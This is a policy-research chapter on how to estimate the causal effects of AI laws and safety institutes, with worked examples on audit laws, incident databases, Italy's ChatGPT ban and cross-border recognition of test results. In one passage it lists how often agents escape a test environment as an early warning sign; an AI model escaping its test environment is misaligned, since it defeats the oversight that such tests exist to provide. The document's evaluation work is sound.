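Suppose country A passes an audit law without these weaknesses. The law requires an outside body, chosen by the regulator, to test every new chatbot release, and a second team to repeat some of the work. Over the next year, fraud losses fall by a fifth, and the minister tells parliament that the law is working.

She may be right, but something else may have caused the fall, such as a new delay on bank transfers. Governments also often pass laws after a bad year. If losses are usually about 100 million and a wave of scams pushed them to 130 million, losses would probably have dropped back without any law.

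A before-and-after comparison can also make a law look worse than it is. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, points out that Europe's share of the world's spending on high-tech research fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018 and the AI Act came later, so neither could have caused that decline. Someone who looked only at the years around 2018 might blame the GDPR for a trend already under way.

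A randomised trial would deal with these problems, but governments don't assign national laws at random, so researchers have to use data from other places or earlier years to estimate what would have happened without the law.

### Comparing changes in two places

A difference-in-differences study needs measurements from before and after the law, both where it applies and where it doesn't. Suppose outside bodies tested 40% of chatbot releases in country A before the law and 70% afterwards. In country B, which has no such law, the share rose from 35% to 55%. The estimated effect is

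(70 − 40) − (55 − 35) = 30 − 20 = 10 percentage points.

The method assumes that without the law, country A's share would have risen by the same 20 points as country B's. Researchers call this assumption *parallel trends*. It doesn't require the two countries to start at the same level. Researchers can check whether the two shares moved together in earlier years. If they did, that makes the assumption more plausible, but something else could still have changed in country A in the same year as the law.

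This assumption is especially likely to fail for AI because the same companies sell in both countries. Suppose 10 of country B's 20 points came from companies that applied country A's law worldwide, since one testing procedure is cheaper to run than two. Without the law, country B's share would have risen by only 10 points. If country A's share would also have risen by 10 points without the law, the law's true effect in country A is 30 − 10 = 20 points, twice the estimate. The estimate is too low because it subtracts the 10 points that the law added in country B.

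Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the Brussels effect as EU regulation setting global standards in practice. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* judged it too soon to test whether the AI Act has had this effect. An evaluator could get some idea of the effect's size by looking separately at companies that sell only in country B. If testing rose by 10 points at those companies and by much more at international ones, the law probably spilled over. Companies that sell in only one country aren't a perfect comparison either, because they may be smaller and less careful.

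Companies can also respond to a law by leaving the country. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why organisations abandon AI systems, describes "regulatory flight", in which organisations avoid developing technology in regions with stricter rules. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 releases, of which outside bodies test 40 in A and 35 in B. Companies then move 20 untested products to B because of a new law in A. Country A's share rises to 40 out of 80, or 50%, and country B's falls to 35 out of 120, or 29%. A difference-in-differences analysis would attribute an increase of about 16 percentage points to the law, even though outside bodies tested no more products than before.

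The choice of start date also affects what a study can detect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to use AI tools. The developers began at different times, so when the researchers simulated a sudden jump in output and measured time from the date of the order, the jump looked like a gradual rise. It was visible only when they measured time from the date each developer began, an approach called a staggered design. Evaluators of an audit law could similarly record when each company began outside testing, but this would measure the effect of testing. They would still need to show that the law caused companies to start.

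### Building a comparison country

When no single country resembles the one with the law, the *synthetic control* method compares it with a weighted average of several countries without the law, chosen to follow it closely in the years before the law passed. Suppose outside testing rose from 36% to 40% in country A over the two years before its law, while it rose from 16% to 20% in country C and from 56% to 60% in country D. An equal mix of C and D matches country A in both years. If outside testing then reaches 70% in country A and 50% in the mix after the law, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points.

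The method needs many years of data from before the law and enough countries that the law hasn't affected. It assumes that a mix of countries that matched country A before the law would have kept matching it without the law. With only two years of data, as here, a match could easily be a coincidence. Both requirements are hard to meet for AI laws, because leading chatbots have existed for only a few years and a law's effects can spill over into every country in the mix.

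The number of countries also limits how sure anyone can be. Researchers usually repeat the analysis as though each of the other countries had passed the law, to see how often an equally large "effect" appears in countries that didn't pass it. With ten comparison countries, country A would have the largest effect of the 11 by chance about 9% of the time, so even that result couldn't meet the usual 5% standard.

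### Using one country's own past

An *interrupted time series* needs no second country. It uses many measurements from one place and tests whether the level or the trend changed when the law began. A simple version is

*Y* = *a* + *bt* + *cL* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*L*,

where *Y* is the number of cases in month *t*, *a* is the starting level, *b* is the earlier trend and *T* is the month the law begins. *L* is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards, so *c* measures a sudden jump and *d* a change in the trend.

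Suppose fraud cases fell by two a month both before and after the law, from 100 to 76 in the year before it and from 76 to 52 in the year after. Then *c* and *d* are both zero, because the cases followed the earlier trend. The yearly average still drops from about 88 to 64, which could be mistaken for an effect of the law.

The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. In AI, last year's trend may be a poor guide to next year's. If the company releases a much better model in the month the law begins, the data can't be used to separate the model's effect from the law's. Comparison with a country that got the same model without the law would help, provided the model affects fraud equally in both countries. That condition would fail if the model suddenly became fluent in country B's language.

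### When better reporting looks like more harm

All three designs depend on measuring the outcome the same way throughout, but a safety law often changes the measurement. Suppose true incidents in country A fall from 100 to 80 after a law that also requires companies to report incidents. The share of incidents that reaches the official database rises from 20% to 40% because of this requirement. Recorded incidents therefore rise by 60%, from 20 to 32, which could make the law appear to have increased incidents.

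Adding a comparison country doesn't solve this. If country B's true incidents fall from 100 to 90 and its reporting share stays at 20%, its recorded incidents fall from 20 to 18. An evaluator who applies difference-in-differences to the records would estimate that the law added 14 incidents, when it prevented 10. Evaluators need an outcome that doesn't depend on the reporting rule, such as the share of people in a random-sample survey who say they have lost money to a scam. They could also ask the victims whether they reported it. If 40% did, the 32 records correspond to about 80 incidents.

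Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate the influences on an incident count. In simplified form,

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share reported.

If use triples and harm per use halves, incidents rise by 50% although each use has become safer. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating use and harm separately, and leaving a trend unclassified when the data are too poor for even a rough estimate. When use grows and harm per use falls, they take this as a sign that existing safeguards work. That inference seems too generous unless someone rules out other causes, such as a shift towards less risky kinds of use.

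Incident databases give unstable counts. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Stanford's AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and all three figures are severe underestimates. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. *The Law of Stop* (2026) counted 1,480 incidents of all kinds in the AI Incident Database in May 2026, going back to 2003. A country's apparent safety record could therefore depend heavily on which database an evaluator uses.

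Mengesha and colleagues' case study covers conversations in which chatbots encouraged users in the United States to self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases in total. Nine of the 12 were individual cases or safety tests, so almost all of the increase must come from the other three, which were composite accounts. One of these drew on OpenAI's statement about its users. If a new law had taken effect in January 2025, a company's decision to publish a figure could have hidden the law's effect on the number of recorded cases.

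Official incident reports may not help outside researchers much. The EU, California and, from 2027, New York require some AI developers to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that none of these rules requires the reports to be public. The Californian and New York rules apply to only a handful of developers and cover only very severe events.

### Few countries and rare disasters

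A study of 10 million users in two countries still compares only one country that has a law with one that doesn't. Any other difference between the countries could explain the result. Economists have the same problem with much older policies. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026) used two decades of data on countries that adopted the euro and still concluded that uncertainty would persist, partly because so few countries had adopted it. There are also few leading AI developers, so one company's change of strategy could shift the average for a whole country.

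The worst harms are too rare for any of these methods. Suppose a country has two severe AI incidents a year on average and a law halves the rate. The chance of a year with no incidents is about 14% without the law and 37% with it, so a quiet year is weak evidence that the law worked. If incidents are independent and the rates stay constant, researchers would need roughly 23 years of data before the law and 23 years after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change, but no AI system will stay the same for 46 years.

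Evaluators of laws against rare disasters will have to use earlier signs, such as whether developers test more, how long safeguards withstand attacks by experts, or how often agents escape a test environment. These signs are useful only if they are connected to the risk of disaster. A law could double the number of tests without making anyone safer if the tests are poor.

### Laws that work before they begin

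Companies read draft laws, so a law can have some of its effect before it applies. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, found that share prices responded to the proposal. If investors took the proposal seriously in 2021, some companies probably began preparing for it then.

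When companies prepare for a law early, its effect looks smaller if the evaluation starts from the legal date. In the testing example, suppose country A's share was 30% before the government announced the law and rose to 40% as companies prepared for it, while country B's share stayed at 35%. An evaluator who starts from the announcement gets (70 − 30) − (55 − 35) = 20 points, while one who starts from the legal date gets 10. The announcement is usually the better starting point, though it isn't always clear which of many drafts and speeches companies believed.

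Governments have introduced rules at different times, so evaluators can compare places that already have a rule with places that don't yet. Jarroba's *AI Regulation* gives the EU's revised dates for its rules on high-risk systems, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes the Illinois rules for employers.

| Start | Rule | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Illinois employers must give notice of AI use in employment decisions and may not use it to discriminate | Employers in states without such a rule | Large employers may use one procedure nationwide |
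| August 2026 | The EU can enforce its rules for general-purpose models | The same developers' practices outside the EU | Developers often sell the same model worldwide |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act for frontier developers | Developers or products the act doesn't cover | It covers few developers, and they sell in every state |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk systems, first in areas such as hiring, then in products such as medical devices | Systems with the earlier date against those with the later one | Companies may have prepared for the original dates, in August 2026 and August 2027 |

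The last comparison is attractive because both groups are in the same countries, although a hiring tool and a medical device differ in many other ways. Evaluators can use any of these dates only if someone has measured the outcome beforehand. By late 2026 it was too late to collect a baseline for the first two, so evaluators will depend on whatever records companies and regulators kept.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

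Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT is the cleanest natural experiment so far. The country's data-protection authority blocked the service over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Companies had almost no warning and so no time to prepare, and neighbouring countries kept access.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France, using records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. In the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, the chance that an Italian developer released a piece of software fell by about half, or 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, but the effect then faded. The abstract described this as a 50% fall in output, but the fall appeared in only one of four measures of activity, and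 only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation.

A year later, the researchers replaced this version with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered over 36,000 developers, added Spain as a comparison, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though Italians closed slightly fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks). Less experienced developers, however, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes.

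Kreitmeir and Raschky tested the result with two fake bans, one dated a week before the real ban and one before Easter the previous year. If ordinary differences between Italy and its neighbours explained the findings, the fake bans should have produced similar effects, and they mostly didn't. Dropping each comparison country in turn also made little difference. However, the main finding for the same ban went from a 50% fall to no overall effect because the same researchers changed the sample and the outcome. This is a good reason to be cautious about any single study of an AI rule, including the later version.

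Italians also got around the ban with tools that hide a user's location, which Kreitmeir and Raschky found by applying synthetic control to daily data from EU countries. GitHub's AI coding assistant stayed available throughout. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, adds that some developers in the study may not have been using ChatGPT before the ban. The results therefore show the effect of restricting one product, with some evasion, rather than the effect of removing access to AI.

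*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban with a different design, comparing Italy with France or Portugal before, during and after the ban. This design could show whether the effects reversed when the ban was lifted. A reversal would be stronger evidence than a single change, because an unrelated event would have to begin and end on the same dates to explain it.

None of this research measured what the ban was for. The authority wanted to protect personal data, and the studies counted code.

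### Studies of other AI rules

The best recent attempt to study several AI laws at once is about American elections. From 2019 to 2025, 26 US states passed laws that banned deceptive AI-generated election content or required campaigns to label it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) uses detection software to estimate how much of the content in 12,977 candidates' websites, emails and social media posts came from AI.

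In a comparison across states, candidates under a labelling law used about 6% more AI content than those without a law, and candidates under a ban used about 15% more. It's unlikely that a ban encouraged AI use. States where campaigns already used a lot of AI may have been more likely to pass laws.

Gueorguieva and colleagues then used a method related to difference-in-differences that removes fixed differences between states and changes common to all states in a given year. The overall difference shrank to −0.018 on a transformed scale (95% confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023), which is consistent with no effect. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI under a law (−0.035, interval −0.064 to −0.005), but candidates for state and local office showed no clear difference. The researchers warn that even the federal result isn't evidence that the laws changed behaviour.

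The outcome also fits the laws poorly, because they mostly cover deceptive content, while the study counted any AI content it could detect, including a harmless paragraph about road repairs. A law could have stopped every deepfake and barely changed this measure. The image detector also matched an earlier study's labels on only 78.3% of 340 test images, and most of its errors were missed AI images. The researchers checked 505 social media posts with images that the software had flagged and found no AI labels. This suggests labelling is rare, although many of those images probably didn't legally need a label.

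Research on the EU AI Act mostly concerns business. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* found that when the Commission proposed the act, share prices rose more for companies that had a strong EU presence and were hiring quickly in AI. Investors may have expected these companies' experience of EU rules to become an advantage. Results are mixed in other research on start-ups, patents and medical devices around the same announcement.

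Surveys are more common but provide weaker evidence. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that one-third of European developers at small technology companies said in a survey that they had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules. A survey can't show what they would have done without the rules. It also can't show whether the change was a loss, since removing a feature that leaks customers' data may be what a regulator intended.

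The GDPR is older and should offer better evidence, but researchers have mostly studied its effect on innovation. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* concludes from this work that the law probably did some damage, including to revenue and venture funding. Desmet (2025), a master's thesis that applies synthetic control to AI patents, publications and investment between 2014 and 2020, describes the earlier findings as contradictory.

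These studies measure code, campaign material, share prices, investment and product features, but none measures harm. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published causal estimate of whether any AI law has reduced fraud, injury, discrimination or any other harm.

### Tracing what a safety institute changed

A country has only one national safety institute, and no one can observe the same country without it. Evaluators can still use *contribution analysis*, in which they set out the steps by which the institute is supposed to reduce harm, collect evidence for each step, and look for other explanations. They can then conclude that the institute probably did or didn't contribute to a result, but they can't measure how much it contributed.

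Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a natural programme to evaluate. According to Parallel Parliament, the AI minister said in March 2026 that the government, working with industry and allies, had "improved AI model security". He didn't credit AISI alone, but in another answer that day he said the institute works with companies to assess and manage risks. An evaluator could test the claim in five steps.

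| Step | Evidence needed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI tests a model before release | Access records, dated test logs, proof that the tested version was the released one | Nothing, if the records are complete |
| AISI finds a weakness and tells the developer | A dated report that describes the attack | The developer's own testers had already found it |
| The developer changes the safeguard | Change records, emails, separate interviews with engineers | The developer had planned the update anyway |
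| Misuse becomes harder | The same attack, and new ones, on the versions before and after the change | The model improved for other reasons |
| Fewer people suffer harm | Victim surveys, bank and police data | Better policing, or criminals who changed methods |

Public evidence for the early steps is good, since AISI has tested dozens of models and published weaknesses in several. Public evidence for the third step is thin, because the records that would settle it belong to the companies. There is some sign of the fourth step, because experts needed about 40 times as long to break one recent system as an earlier one. But AISI made that measurement itself, and the result doesn't show that AISI's advice caused the improvement, since developers have their own reasons to stop people from using their products to make weapons. Nobody has yet shown that the fifth step happened.

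*Process tracing* examines a single link in more detail by considering how likely each piece of evidence would be if the explanation were true, and if it were false. In the third step, for example, a change that came before AISI's report would rule out the report as the cause. A later change would be only weak evidence for the explanation, since an update that was already planned could also follow the report.

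A message from an engineer saying "fix the attack AISI sent us" would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AISI caused the change. She expects to find such a message 40% of the time if it did and 2% of the time if it didn't. If she finds one, the probability rises to

(0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 95%.

If she doesn't find one, it falls only to about 38%, because engineers often fix things without recording why. These inputs are judgements, and another evaluator might choose different ones. But writing them down before opening the files at least stops her from deciding afterwards that whatever she found was decisive.

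AISI may also reduce harm without changing any model. Computer Weekly describes one of its reports as an attempt to give technology decision-makers clear data on what AI can do. An evaluator would need to find decisions that the data changed. For instance, after AISI published its results on Mythos, the government wrote to business leaders. The evaluator could ask a sample of those businesses whether they read the letter, what they fixed as a result, and whether they had already planned to fix it.

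### Who has evaluated the evaluators

Outside evaluations of national safety institutes are hard to find. The recent work listed on the *Science and innovation* page of Britain's National Audit Office includes a July 2026 audit of the science department's accounts but no study of AISI. A financial audit checks whether a department's accounts are accurate, not whether £360 million spent on testing made anyone safer.

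The review of another British body, the Alan Turing Institute for AI and data science, is a possible model. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* describes a plan for the institute to set "critical success factors" by September 2026, followed by an independent assessment. UKRI publicly funds the institute, so its review isn't fully independent. But defining success beforehand is sensible, and AISI could do the same with an auditor that doesn't report to its ministers.

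A state audit in New York shows that even a simple check can be useful. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers didn't disclose that they used AI.

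The comptroller's audit didn't measure discrimination, but its findings suggest that many employers may never have complied with the law. A study that found the law had no effect on who gets hired therefore wouldn't be enough to show that bias audits don't work. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a later state audit that found a similar weakness in how the city oversees its own use of AI, which relied on agencies to report their tools themselves.

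### Acting before the evidence arrives

Governments have to decide on AI laws now, with almost no causal evidence about the effects of the laws they already have. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* refers to the "AI evidence dilemma", which arises because AI develops so quickly that its risks are hard to assess.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues for acting early by appealing to the Collingridge dilemma, an older idea about technology in general. When a technology is new, it is easy to change but nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on it. The argument for acting early is stronger for very severe harms, because governments would have to wait for several disasters before they could measure whether a law prevents them. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels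 Effect?* adds that market forces alone won't produce trustworthy AI, since harms are often hard to see and fall on people with little power to contest them.

However, early rules can target the wrong thing. In an opinion piece, the FII Institute (2026) notes that the AI Act treated chatbots outside high-risk areas as a typical example of lower risk, and that they have since become a central concern. Badly placed rules might even do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a company that creates a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for customers. In the model, weak safety rules for the specialist alone could backfire, for example if the creator does less safety work because the law now makes the specialist do it. Suitable standards for both companies improved safety and performance. These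 results are theoretical, so they show that weak rules can backfire but not how often they do.

The case for acting therefore depends on the measure. Suppose country A's audit law costs 5 million a year and, if it works, prevents 11 million of the 110 million in fraud losses. The law is worth having if its chance of working is above 5/11, or about 45%. A duty to report incidents costs less and produces information, so it is worth having at a lower chance of success. A ban on a popular product needs much better evidence, because the product's users lose out immediately and, as in Italy, many may find a way around the ban.

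Governments can also make their laws easier to evaluate. Country A could run its victim survey every year, starting a year before the law begins. It could also choose half of the chatbot companies at random to start outside testing six months before the rest. The delay would leave some customers less protected for half a year, and companies that sell in both countries might start early everywhere. But country A's regulator would have a comparison group under the same government, with the same banks and scammers.

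## Evidence standards and the recognition of results between countries

Country B's regulator may wonder whether she can use the results of audits done under country A's law. Country A's testers examine the same chatbot that people in country B use, and country B may not have the money to test it again.

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites research which found that only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models, and that 75% of the world's clusters of AI processors are in the United States. Access to a closed model can add thousands of dollars to the cost of an evaluation.

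Before relying on a foreign report, a regulator needs to know what standard the testers followed, and she needs enough detail to check that they followed it and a reason to trust them. She also has to decide whether the finding applies in her country. A finding that the model can break into a company network probably holds almost anywhere, because companies everywhere run much the same software. Findings that depend on language or culture are less likely to apply elsewhere. Dias describes how evaluators in India adapted BBQ, a benchmark for social bias that doesn't cover caste. They had to check its question templates by hand, translate them into seven Indian languages and develop new measures before they could run any experiments.

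### What current standards require

The EU's Code of Practice is the most formal standard so far. Developers who sign it commit to testing their most capable models in ways that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. For internal validity, the Code lists practices such as using large enough samples, controlling for confounding variables and keeping test questions out of the training data. For external validity, developers have to account for differences between the test and real use. They can demonstrate reproducibility by having an independent team repeat the test, or by sharing their data, code and methods securely with the EU AI Office.

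Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore check claims that a country relying on published information can't.

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper on general-purpose AI (GPAI), proposed much the same requirements before the Code existed. Its example of poor external validity is Meta's testing of Llama 3, an open-weight model. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests but didn't account for users removing the safeguards, which is cheap to do. The result could be accurate for the model as Meta released it but a poor guide to the harm people could do with it.

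Paskov and colleagues also wanted evaluations to have *portability*, meaning that other institutions can easily run them on their own computers. The Code doesn't include this, although it would help a foreign authority a great deal, because a test that is reproducible in principle may still take its engineers three months to set up. Paskov and colleagues also warn that rigid standards could do harm in a fast-moving field, and propose that a group of independent researchers keep the standards up to date.

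The international network of state institutes published its own principles in February 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. Four mostly help readers of a report. Evaluators should state the purpose of an evaluation before they develop it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The other four concern the test itself. Evaluators should match the set-up to the purpose, check the quality of their results, take steps to make them valid (for example, by reporting uncertainty), and consider different languages and cultures.

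Country B's regulator could use these principles to reject a bad report, but they are too general to ensure that two good reports are comparable. None of the principles sets a minimum sample size or an acceptable error rate for a judge model. The network's July guidance is more specific, but covers only automated tests of models.

The members also listed five unsettled questions. They disagreed about whether evaluators should always use a *risk model*, a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to harm. They also hadn't decided what to prioritise when money and staff are short, how much information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems. The lack of an agreed way to test whole systems is a serious gap for country B, whose citizens use an app.

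### Grading the evidence

Medicine has a more systematic way to judge how far to trust a finding. Under GRADE, a scheme that the World Health Organization (WHO) and many other health bodies use, reviewers rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials usually start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

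- risk of bias, such as a missing comparison group
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, when a study covers different people, measures or outcomes from the ones that matter
- imprecision, when the confidence interval is wide
- publication bias, when disappointing studies have probably gone unpublished

They can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if a larger dose has a larger effect, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

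Trying GRADE on three findings about AI is useful, even though it has no category for AI benchmarks and reviewers normally apply it to all the studies on a question at once. The first and last rows below use the invented fraud example, and the middle row uses the biology trial by Hong and colleagues.

| Evidence | Claim | Start | Reasons to lower the rating | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter on, harmful answers fall from 7% to 2% of 1,000 English requests | The filter reduces fraud in country B | High | Indirectness (two levels): the requests were in another language, and answers aren't fraud losses. Risk of bias (one level): the company wrote the requests | Very low |
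| 4 of 77 novices finish laboratory tasks with AI, and 5 of 76 without it | AI models from mid-2025 made little difference to novices | High | Imprecision (two levels): the interval runs from a 76% fall in the success rate to a 162% rise | Low |
| Fraud losses fall by a fifth in the year after country A's audit law | The law reduced fraud | Low | Risk of bias (one level): there was no comparison group | Very low |

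The benchmark result starts with a high rating because switching a filter on and off is a controlled experiment. The rating falls to very low because the claim goes far beyond what was tested. A claim only that the filter reduces harmful answers to English requests like these would be rated moderate, and could be rated high if outsiders wrote the requests. The biology trial's rating would also drop to very low if the trial were used as evidence about the models of late 2026.

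A large effect could in principle raise the rating for the law. Under GRADE's usual guide, reviewers raise the rating by one level if the risk at least halves and by two if it falls by at least four-fifths. A fall of one-fifth is too small, and reviewers shouldn't raise the rating of a study that already has a serious risk of bias.

A rating of very low means that the evidence barely helps anyone decide, not that the law failed. Reviewers can also disagree about how far to lower a rating, so those in country A might take off one level for indirectness where those in country B take off two. But because reviewers have to give reasons, regulators can argue about whether results from England apply in country B, which is much more productive than arguing about whether the study is "good".

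### What evaluators should disclose

Readers cannot assess a report that leaves out the sample size or the wording of the requests. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the country's industry department (ISED), Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, it says, they should disclose the evaluation's purpose and method, the exact model or system and its settings, the uncertainty and other limitations, and any conflicts of interest.

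The institute makes exceptions for three kinds of material: dangerous information such as questions about making weapons, methods for getting past safeguards, and test questions that developers could train on. It suggests giving different readers different levels of detail. For example, testers who find a jailbreak might give the developer the full method and share it securely with other governments' institutes, but tell the public only in general terms what they tested and found.

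These exceptions are sensible, but they make results harder to replicate. If country A keeps its fraud requests secret, country B has to write its own from the published description. When the two scores differ, country B can't rerun the original requests to find out why.

The Canadian institute points out that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may have to withhold a large share of a test's questions, not just a few. Withholding more questions helps keep the test usable next year but makes this year's result harder for outsiders to check.

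Sharing secret material with trusted governments reduces the drawbacks of secrecy, but mostly for countries that others already trust. The Canadian institute gives members of the international network as an example of such governments, but country B may not be a member. Country A could invite someone from country B to inspect the secret requests on site. It could also publish each set of requests after replacing it, so that outsiders could eventually find mistakes.

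### How countries recognise each other's laboratories

Countries that trade in ordinary goods have long had to decide whether to accept each other's test results, and they have largely solved this problem by checking laboratories instead of repeating tests. For example, if a laboratory in country B tests toys for lead before a company exports them to country A, country A can check the laboratory instead of testing the toys again.

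The laboratory first chooses a scope for its accreditation, such as measuring lead in paint by a particular method. It then has to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The standard requires it to show that its staff can use the method properly, to calibrate its instruments against recognised references, to estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, to keep records that let someone retrace a result, and to protect its staff from pressure to change results.

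Next, country B's accreditation body sends assessors, including someone who knows the method, to inspect the laboratory and watch the staff at work. The assessors also look at the laboratory's *proficiency tests*, in which several laboratories measure the same material. A common score is

*z* = (laboratory's result − reference value)/standard deviation.

If the paint contains 80 milligrams of lead per kilogram, the standard deviation is 4 and the laboratory reports 90, its *z* score is 2.5. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory and one above 3 or below −3 is unsatisfactory, so 2.5 is a warning to look for a mistake. A laboratory that passes the assessment is accredited only for the scope it chose, and the assessors return regularly.

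Accreditation bodies in different countries also review one another against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. A body that passes can join the mutual recognition arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) began in 2001. Members agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own, so a buyer in country A can rely on the toy report without knowing anything about the laboratory.

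The arrangement is between accreditation bodies, and governments don't have to accept the results unless their own laws or treaties require it. Each country also keeps its own limit for lead. Separating measurements from limits in this way would suit AI, because countries A and B could accept the same measurement of the fraud filter and still disagree about whether a 90% block rate is high enough.

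AI safety testing doesn't yet meet several of the conditions that allow countries to recognize each other's laboratory results. Laboratories need an agreed method for measuring a well-defined quantity, and resistance to fraud is much harder to define than the amount of lead in paint. They also need reference materials with a known value, but there is no agreed AI system with a known rate of harmful answers. An institute could create a rough substitute by planting weaknesses in an open-weight model and checking which laboratories find them.

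Proficiency testing also requires a good estimate of how much results normally vary between laboratories, which the network's joint exercises didn't provide. And every laboratory needs the same sample, but a company can change its chatbot overnight, and a developer or its government can keep a new model from foreign testers, as Britain found in autumn 2026.

Common Criteria, an arrangement for the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, is probably the closest precedent. About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, but the worldwide arrangement mostly covers lower levels of assurance and products tested against jointly written requirements. Governments can also make exceptions for national security. Even with shared methods, then, many countries want to do the most sensitive tests themselves. They would probably be at least as cautious about AI models that can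 write cyberattacks, so recognition could start with routine tests, such as whether a chatbot refuses direct requests for scam letters.

### When states review each other

Governments can review each other's programmes to check whether each country enforces its audit law, which laboratory accreditation does not show. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has organised such reviews since the early 1990s.

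In a FATF *mutual evaluation*, a country first submits its laws and data. Experts from other governments compare them with the FATF's 40 recommendations, then spend about two weeks in the country interviewing officials, police and banks. They grade its laws separately from how well its system works in practice. A country might have an excellent law on reporting suspicious payments and still get a poor grade for effectiveness because its police ignore the reports. The member governments debate the draft report, and the FATF publishes the final version.

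The FATF grades countries' laws separately from how well those laws work, which reveals gaps between the two. In a 2022 review of its own work, it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had substantial difficulty taking effective action.

The FATF can also put pressure on countries with serious weaknesses by placing them on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks and investors more cautious. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. It is hard to see what could put similar pressure on countries over AI, at least on those that build the leading models. A country that builds its own models may not need anyone else's approval to use them,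 whereas few banks can avoid the international financial system.

In the WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* (JEE), a country volunteers to be evaluated and first scores its own ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Foreign experts then visit for about a week, discuss the evidence with officials, and agree with them on scores from 1 to 5 in 19 areas, such as laboratories and immunisation. A low score carries no penalty, which may make officials franker, but they can still bargain for a higher one.

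### Did preparedness scores predict COVID-19 deaths?

COVID-19 was an unusually good test of whether such scores predict outcomes. Researchers compared deaths with JEE scores and with the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University had compiled from public information on 195 countries. The index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in 2019, but both then did badly compared with other rich countries.

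Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology & Infection*, found that the index and the JEE agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82. But countries with higher scores had reported slightly more deaths per million people by July 2020, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE. Neither score significantly predicted deaths once the researchers accounted for factors such as the share of people over 65, so two reviews can agree closely and still fail to predict the outcome people care about.

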